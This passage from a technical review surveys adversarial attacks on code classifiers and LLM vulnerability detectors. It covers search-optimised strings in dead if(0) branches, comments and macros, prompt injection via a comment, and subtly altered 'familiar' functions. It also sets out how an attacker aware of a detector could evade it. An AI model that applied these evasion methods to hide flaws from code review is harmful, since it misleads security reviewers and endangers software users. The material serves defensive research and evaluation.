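The main dataset had 125,000 clean Java programs and 31,250 altered by each attack. The researchers split it at random into training, validation and test sets, so all four attacks appeared in both training and testing. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent overall and 93.1 per cent for DAMP. MHM, ALERT and CodeFooler only rename identifiers, and the paper doesn't report how many DAMP samples contained an unused declaration, so it gives no separate result for dead code. If the DAMP samples did include declarations, the same template, `int ___;`, appeared in both training and testing.

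In a second experiment, Ghannoum and Ghafari left each attack out of the training data in turn and tested the detector on it. Accuracy was 92.5 per cent for DAMP, 95.1 for MHM and 93.8 for ALERT, but only 60.9 for CodeFooler; guessing would give 50. (The text also gives 68.6 for CodeFooler, but the reported average of 85.6 fits the lower figure.) The researchers found that CodeFooler barely changed the embeddings. The other three results are more encouraging, but the detector had still trained on other renaming attacks. It might also have learned to recognise formatting traces left by the attack software. Running clean programs through the same software would show whether it had.

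The comparison with ONION is unreliable because the paper reports ONION's accuracy as about 91 per cent in a table but 42 to 54 per cent in the text.

We can only infer how well this method would detect each kind of dead code. The detector should easily learn a fixed template that appears in its training data, but it might then miss a new template, as retrained classifiers often do. A name chosen by search has to move the attacked model's representation far enough to change the label, so it may also affect the detector's embeddings. Among learned insertions, DIP looks for the positions that most change CodeBERT's summary of the program, which could make its insertions easier to detect with CodeBERT. Strike keeps the candidates whose vectors are closest to the original's, so its insertions should be harder to detect.

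### False alarms on honest code

Ordinary programs also contain unused variables and debugging branches, so dead code alone doesn't show that a program was attacked. When attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can mean that most flagged programs are clean. Similarly, a template that also occurs in clean code is weak evidence of poisoning.

Suppose a company checks 100,000 functions, of which 100 contain an attack and 2 per cent of the others contain ordinary dead code. The first two rows below are for invented detectors, and the last two apply published error rates to the same functions.

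| Detector | Attacks flagged | Honest functions flagged | Share of alarms that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags all dead code | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
| Spares nine in ten honest cases but misses a fifth of attacks | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| CodeGarrison | 92 | 3,751 | 2.4% |
| OSeql on defect detection | about 100 | about 55,000 | 0.2% |

The figures in CodeGarrison's row come from a test on 20,000 clean and 20,000 altered programs. CodeGarrison flagged 751 of the clean programs, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct because half of the programs were altered.

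The detectors also make mistakes on different kinds of code. OSeql should ignore most legitimate debugging branches, since removing one seldom changes the label, but it flags live lines that matter to the prediction. A language model may be able to distinguish legitimate dead code from inserted code. Sun and colleagues compared 20 functions containing legitimate dead code with 20 containing an inserted branch. They measured each function's perplexity with and without the dead code, and the average difference was −0.267 for legitimate code and 0.150 for inserted code. Legitimate dead code seems to have made functions slightly more predictable, perhaps because programmers write it to fit the context. The sample is too small to give a false alarm rate, and the inserted branch, which printed "fail", was not written to fit the surrounding code.

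How much a false alarm matters depends on what the defender does next. Reviewing thousands of harmless functions would take a lot of staff time. Masking one name is much less disruptive, so the outlier test can be useful even with false alarms that would be unacceptable if each one blocked a developer's change.

### Attackers who know the detector

Tsai and colleagues tested DePA against an attacker who knows about it and uses a genetic algorithm to search for triggers that stay below its threshold. With a population of 100 triggers, DePA's F1 on one dataset fell from about 0.28 to 0.19 within ten rounds and then levelled off. DePA still detected some triggers, but the search only combined parts of a grammar. The researchers didn't test lines that a language model had written to suit each program.

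The papers on the outlier test, OSeql, CodePurify and CodeGarrison report no comparable test. Leaving an attack out of CodeGarrison's training data shows how it handles an unfamiliar attack, but none of the four attacks was designed to evade CodeGarrison.

The outlier test looks especially easy to evade. An attacker who knows the threshold can calculate the distance for every name in the vocabulary and restrict the DAMP search to names that pass. This might make the attack less successful, but code2vec has a large vocabulary, and the result for `load` suggests that some effective names already pass. The test also masks only one variable, so an attacker could add a second declaration with an even stranger name as a decoy, and the defender would mask that one instead.

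Against OSeql, an attacker could insert two lines that can each change the label alone. Deleting either one wouldn't change the label back, because the other would remain. The same redundancy might defeat CodePurify, which replaces only the most influential element. Against CodeGarrison, the attacker could train a similar detector and reject any insertion that it flags. Ghannoum and Ghafari cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples.

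## Large language models as the classifier

Models such as code2vec and CodeBERT need training on labelled examples before they can name methods or detect defects. A large language model can skip this step, so a developer can paste a function into a prompt, ask whether it is vulnerable, and get an answer in words. The model's training data included much ordinary code, some of it dead, and it can often explain correctly that the body of `if (0)` never runs.

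Even if a large language model can explain that a branch never runs, the branch can still affect its classification. The model computes its answer from all the tokens in the prompt, including those in the dead branch. Training may have taught it to give those tokens little weight, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### One string for 5,000 functions

The most detailed test of dead code against these models is *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, which Sun, Oprea and Wong published in February 2026. They collected 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions from public datasets: 3,000 from PrimeVul and 1,000 each from BigVul and DiverseVul. Their prompt told the model to label each function "vulnerable" or "benign" and name the vulnerable variable, without explaining its answer.

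They compared five edits:

- a new name for one variable, used throughout the function
- a comment above the function
- an unused macro above the function (a macro is a name that the preprocessor replaces with other text)
- a logging call above the function, in an `#ifdef` block that the preprocessor discards
- an `if (0)` branch just before the function's closing brace, containing only a text string

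Each edit contains a string that the attacker found by search. In the renaming attack, this string is the new name. The other four edits combine it with reassuring words such as "benign" or "verified".

To find the string, the attacker takes ten vulnerable functions and looks for the *s* that maximises

*J*(*s*) = average over the ten functions of [ log *p*(benign) − log *p*(vulnerable) ]

where both probabilities are the model's after the attacker has inserted *s*. If the model gives "vulnerable" a probability of 0.9 and "benign" 0.1, the difference is about −2.2, and the label changes once it rises above zero. At each step, the attacker uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, much as in HotFlip, then tests 256 candidate strings and keeps the best. After up to 500 steps the string is final, and the attacker inserts it unchanged into every function. Each insertion is therefore a fixed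 template, although finding it takes a long search.

In the main experiment, Sun, Oprea and Wong ran this search on one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and used the resulting strings against six others. They used GCC to check the same strings only in PrimeVul functions that CodeAstra, one of the six models, had flagged, and every dead branch passed. For other functions they relied on the Tree-sitter parser, which found no new errors in at least 99.4 per cent of those with a dead branch.

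### Results for each kind of edit

The second column of the table shows the percentage of the 5,000 functions that each model flagged before the attack. The other columns show the percentage of those flagged functions that the model labelled "benign" after the edit.

| Model | Flagged before attack | New name | Comment | `#ifdef` block | Macro | Dead branch | At least one edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
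| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.42 | 26.94 | 91.53 | 98.84 | 85.81 | 63.15 | 99.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.04 | 34.66 | 64.50 | 99.03 | 96.33 | 59.79 | 99.68 |
| CodeAstra 7B | 69.08 | 4.72 | 78.60 | 42.59 | 75.48 | 72.12 | 95.00 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.04 | 1.31 | 4.00 | 0.18 | 86.83 | 1.58 | 87.72 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 46.00 | 31.09 | 65.48 | 71.61 | 42.35 | 19.09 | 87.00 |
| GPT-5-mini (August 2025) | 73.62 | 10.62 | 18.34 | 28.14 | 21.57 | 17.58 | 44.04 |

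The dead branch changed 60 to 72 per cent of verdicts on three of the open-weight models but less than 2 per cent on StarCoder2. It changed just under a fifth on the two OpenAI models, which for GPT-5-mini was about 650 of the 3,681 vulnerable functions it had found.

The dead branch was never the most effective edit, but it was also the only one placed at the end of the function. The comment, macro and `#ifdef` block came before the start. Position made a large difference for comments. With strings optimised against Llama 3.1 8B itself, a comment succeeded 42 per cent of the time above the function, 23 per cent in the middle and 75 per cent below it. The researchers didn't move the dead branch, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference comes from the kind of edit.

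A high detection rate doesn't guarantee robustness. CodeAstra found 69 per cent of the flaws, and at least one of the five edits hid 95 per cent of those. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for code, also found little correlation between a detector's ordinary accuracy and its robustness.

False alarms complicate the comparison further. CodeAstra flagged 70 per cent of 500 harmless functions as vulnerable and GPT-5-mini 54 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A model that often labels code "vulnerable" should be harder to push towards "benign", so some of GPT-5-mini's resistance may only reflect a bias towards the "vulnerable" label.

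### What the text in the branch does

The dead branch isn't a good test of whether a detector can resolve a simple condition, although Sun, Oprea and Wong present it as one. The text string would have no effect even if the branch ran. A model could correctly treat `if (0)` as false and still become more likely to answer "benign" because of the tokens in the string. The prompt forbade explanations, so the answers don't show how the model interpreted the condition.

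The study also did not test a dead branch with ordinary contents for comparison. In its closest test, which used comments, random tokens changed 13.2 per cent of verdicts and an optimised string of the same length changed 91.5 per cent (matching the result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B). If dead branches behave similarly, most of their effect comes from the optimised text, and a leftover debugging branch would rarely change a verdict.

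Searching on the target model itself raised the dead branch's success rate from 60 to 87 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, from 72 to 98 per cent on CodeAstra and from 2 to 33 per cent on StarCoder2. For comments on Llama, the direct search had a lower success rate than the borrowed string, 42 per cent against 64.5 per cent, perhaps because it got stuck on a poor solution. Most of the study's figures come from a single search. When the researchers repeated the renaming search three times, the results had standard deviations of 7 to 11 percentage points, so small differences between edits may be due to chance.

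One string works on a surprising number of programs and models, whereas the lines that fooled code2vec seldom worked so widely. The task may explain part of the difference. code2vec chooses from a huge number of method names, while these detectors choose between two labels, so a string associated with harmless code pushes every prediction toward the label the attacker wants.

The model used for the search also affects how often the attack succeeds, although the researchers tested this only for renaming. Names found on Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters changed 6 to 7 per cent of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's verdicts. Names found on the 14-billion-parameter model changed 27 per cent, and names found on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B itself changed 93 per cent. Against GPT-5-mini, moving the search from the 14-billion to the 32-billion model raised the success rate only from 10.6 to 13.4 per cent.

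An attacker may not need a search, because language models sometimes treat text inside the code as part of the request. In a separate test, the researchers added a comment containing a "benign" answer in the format the prompt specified. This changed 55 to 99 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. The test used prompt injection rather than dead code, but a string in a dead branch could presumably carry the same text.

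### Retraining on all five edits

Sun, Oprea and Wong then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correctly labelled vulnerable functions containing each of the five edits, plus unaltered vulnerable functions and 500 harmless ones. They searched for new strings against the retrained model instead of reusing the old ones. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Edit | Before retraining | After retraining |
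|---|---|---|
| New name | 43.49 | 89.56 |
| Comment | 42.01 | 0.16 |
| `#ifdef` block | 99.03 | 0.00 |
| Macro | 65.46 | 16.91 |
| Dead branch | 86.66 | 68.20 |

The model mostly did not learn to ignore code under `if (0)`, even though the dead branch had the same shape in training and testing and only the string inside it was new. Dead branches may be harder to learn than comments and `#ifdef` blocks, which have distinctive markers, because a dead branch looks like live code except for its condition. Retraining also made renaming twice as effective, and the share of unaltered flaws the model found fell from 31.0 to 24.7 per cent.

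Adversarial training had worked far better for code2vec than for Llama, but the attacker on code2vec searched only briefly for a single variable name. The attacker on Llama could change a whole string over hundreds of steps.

### Junk code that nobody optimised

In *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested edits that, unlike the optimised strings, were not tuned to fool a detector. They used 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. GPT-4o rewrote each file in 12 ways, and the researchers checked and corrected the results by hand. They then asked 15 models to find the flaw and counted an answer as correct only if it named the right type.

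Only one of the 12 rewrites inserts inert code. It adds opaque predicates and junk code with plausible names. The table compares it with virtualisation, the most damaging rewrite, which turns the program into instructions for a small interpreter included in the same file. The figures show the percentage of flaws the model identified.

| Language | Model | Original | Junk code | Virtualisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
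| Solidity | DeepSeek-V3 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| Solidity | DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| Solidity | o3-mini | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| C++ | DeepSeek-R1 | 24 | 17 | 5 |
| C++ | Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 20 | 5 |
| C++ | Qwen2.5-32B | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Python | DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Python | GPT-4o | 27 | 23 | 18 |
| C | DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| C | DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 26 | 5 |
| C | GPT-4o | 16 | 11 | 3 |

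Junk code usually lowered scores by a few percentage points. The C++ set has only 84 files, so DeepSeek-R1's drop from 24 to 17 per cent amounts to about six files. These drops are small compared with those from the optimised branches, although the two studies define success differently.

The two Qwen models found more C++ flaws when junk code was inserted. Other rewrites also improved results; deleting comments, for example, raised DeepSeek-R1's result on C from 29 to 35 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation can remove misleading cues. This is plausible for deleting comments, but inserting junk code doesn't remove anything.

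A simpler explanation is that strange code makes a model more likely to report a problem. When the researchers counted a report of any type of flaw as a success, Qwen2.5-14B's success rate on the C files rose from 39 per cent to 63 per cent with junk code. Every file in the study contained a flaw, so reporting flaws more often could only raise this rate. Testing files without flaws would have shown whether false alarms rose as well. *LLMxCPG* (2025), which presents a detector combining a language model with a graph of the program, provides some evidence that they do. Under a set of edits that included unexecuted code, the detector's recall on PrimeVul rose but its precision fell.

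### Size and robustness

Li and colleagues report in their main text that models below about 8 billion parameters lose many more detections under obfuscation than larger ones, and that growth beyond that size brings little further benefit. But in their summary of the finding, they say nearly the opposite, that models of 8 billion parameters or more often lose detections more readily than smaller ones.

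The data would make a size boundary hard to establish in any case. Only two of the models of known size have fewer than 8 billion parameters. Both are 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so a trait specific to that family could be mistaken for an effect of size.

The researchers also calculate losses as a share of all cases, including those where the model had missed the flaw from the start. For Solidity, they report that obfuscation hid a previously detected flaw in 2,475 of 23,040 cases, or 10.7 per cent, where 23,040 is 128 files times 12 rewrites times 15 models. A model that finds few flaws has few to lose, so it can look robust. Dividing each model's losses by the number of cases in which it had originally found the flaw would remove this effect.

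### Live code that looks dead

In all these attacks, deleting the inserted code would restore the original program. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, describe an attack for which deletion isn't enough. It relies on the tendency of language models to recognise a common piece of code and assume that it does what such code usually does. The following example uses one of their functions:

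```
def is_vowel(c):
    return c in "aeioAEIOU"

if not is_vowel('u'):
    update_log()
```

The list of vowels lacks a lower-case "u", so `is_vowel('u')` is false and `update_log()` runs. A model that recognises the vowel check but overlooks the missing letter will conclude that the call to `update_log()` is dead. If `not` were removed from the condition, the call would be dead, and the same model would conclude that it is live.

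Let *P* be a familiar function, *P′* a slightly changed version, and *f* the model's prediction of what a function returns. The attacker needs a *P′* that returns something different from *P* when run, while *f*(*P′*) stays about the same as *f*(*P*). The attacker then makes a branch depend on what *P′* returns.

To find such functions, Bernstein and colleagues had GPT-4o write a common algorithm and make a small change to it. They ran both versions to confirm that the results differed, and checked whether GPT-4o still predicted the original result for the changed version. Two sets of 1,000 attempts, one based on textbook algorithms and the other on real-world code, yielded 81 and 88 working examples at about one US cent per attempt. New examples were still appearing at the end, so a defender couldn't simply list them all.

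They inserted ten of these functions into 50 short Python programs and asked three models to predict each program's output. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original program | With the correct familiar function | With the altered function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 93.5 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3 | 77.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2 | 88.2 | 24.1 |

The middle column shows that the extra code alone did little harm. GPT-4o's accuracy of 8.9 per cent is low partly because the researchers selected examples that had already fooled it, but they hadn't selected examples against the other two models. Translating the functions into C, Rust and Go gave similar results, with average accuracy between 19 and 25 per cent. Replacing all the names with random strings raised accuracy only from 11.7 to 18.9 per cent. The models evidently relied on the code's structure,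 whereas code2vec had relied mainly on names.

A dead-code remover must keep `update_log()` because the call is live. An optimising compiler might work out that the condition is always true and make the call unconditional. That would help, but it requires evaluating code rather than deleting it. A language model used as the remover might make the same mistake and delete the live call. Bernstein and colleagues accept that running or symbolically analysing the program could expose the trick, but argue that this would lose the speed that makes language models attractive for reviewing code.

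Their main task was predicting output, so the results don't show how often the method would hide a vulnerability from a detector.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

In a further test, Bernstein and colleagues explained the attack to the models with an example, and told them to check the logic instead of relying on familiar structure. This warning did not change average accuracy on the altered programs, which stayed at 16.7 per cent. Accuracy rose from 24.1 to 27.0 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fell slightly for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

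In a small exploratory test, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, correctly interpreted most of the functions that had fooled the other models. The test covered OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One exception was a routine for computing powers, in which a condensed line sets a number to zero when it should leave it unchanged. Inserting it reduced the three models' average accuracy from 100 to 13 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1 got every attempt wrong.

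There is less evidence on how reasoning affects a model's handling of inert code. GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers, resisted the optimised strings better overall than the other five models, but it is also newer and raises many false alarms. On dead branches alone, it was only slightly better (17.58 per cent) than GPT-4o (19.09 per cent).

Li and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, and concluded that reasoning made the Qwen and Llama families more likely to lose detections under obfuscation. This conclusion depends on the same way of counting losses. For junk code alone, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons, and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't, differed little. R1 lost two points on Solidity and three on C, while V3 lost three points on Solidity and none on C.

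The same study tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot with GPT-5 and Codex with GPT-5-Codex, on small sets of files. One set contained the five Solidity files on which obfuscation had hurt the other models most. Codex identified all five flaws both before and after GPT-4o added junk code, but five files are too few to show that it is robust.

None of these experiments included the strongest models of autumn 2026. The newest models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-Codex and Claude Opus 4.1, all from August or September 2025. Later models may resist plain dead branches better, but Claude Opus 4.1's failure on the power routine is a reason to test this rather than assume it.

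A model's explanation isn't strong evidence that it ignored the dead code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found that studies commonly report invented or misleading justifications, even when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. A model could output that a branch never runs, and the text inside that branch could still change its verdict.

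It may be safer to remove dead code before asking the model for a verdict. *DCE-LLM* (2025) describes a tool that could do this. The paper reports that language models struggle to locate dead code in long inputs, so the tool uses a small CodeBERT model to pick out suspicious lines and a fine-tuned language model to explain and remove them. Attacks such as DIP can fool CodeBERT classifiers, so an attacker might also be able to hide lines from the CodeBERT model used here. To measure the benefit of removal, a researcher could give the same detector each attacked function in three forms: unchanged, with a request to identify dead code before judging, and with the dead code already removed. If the detector did much worse on the second form than on the third, it would still be responding to code that it had been told to set aside.
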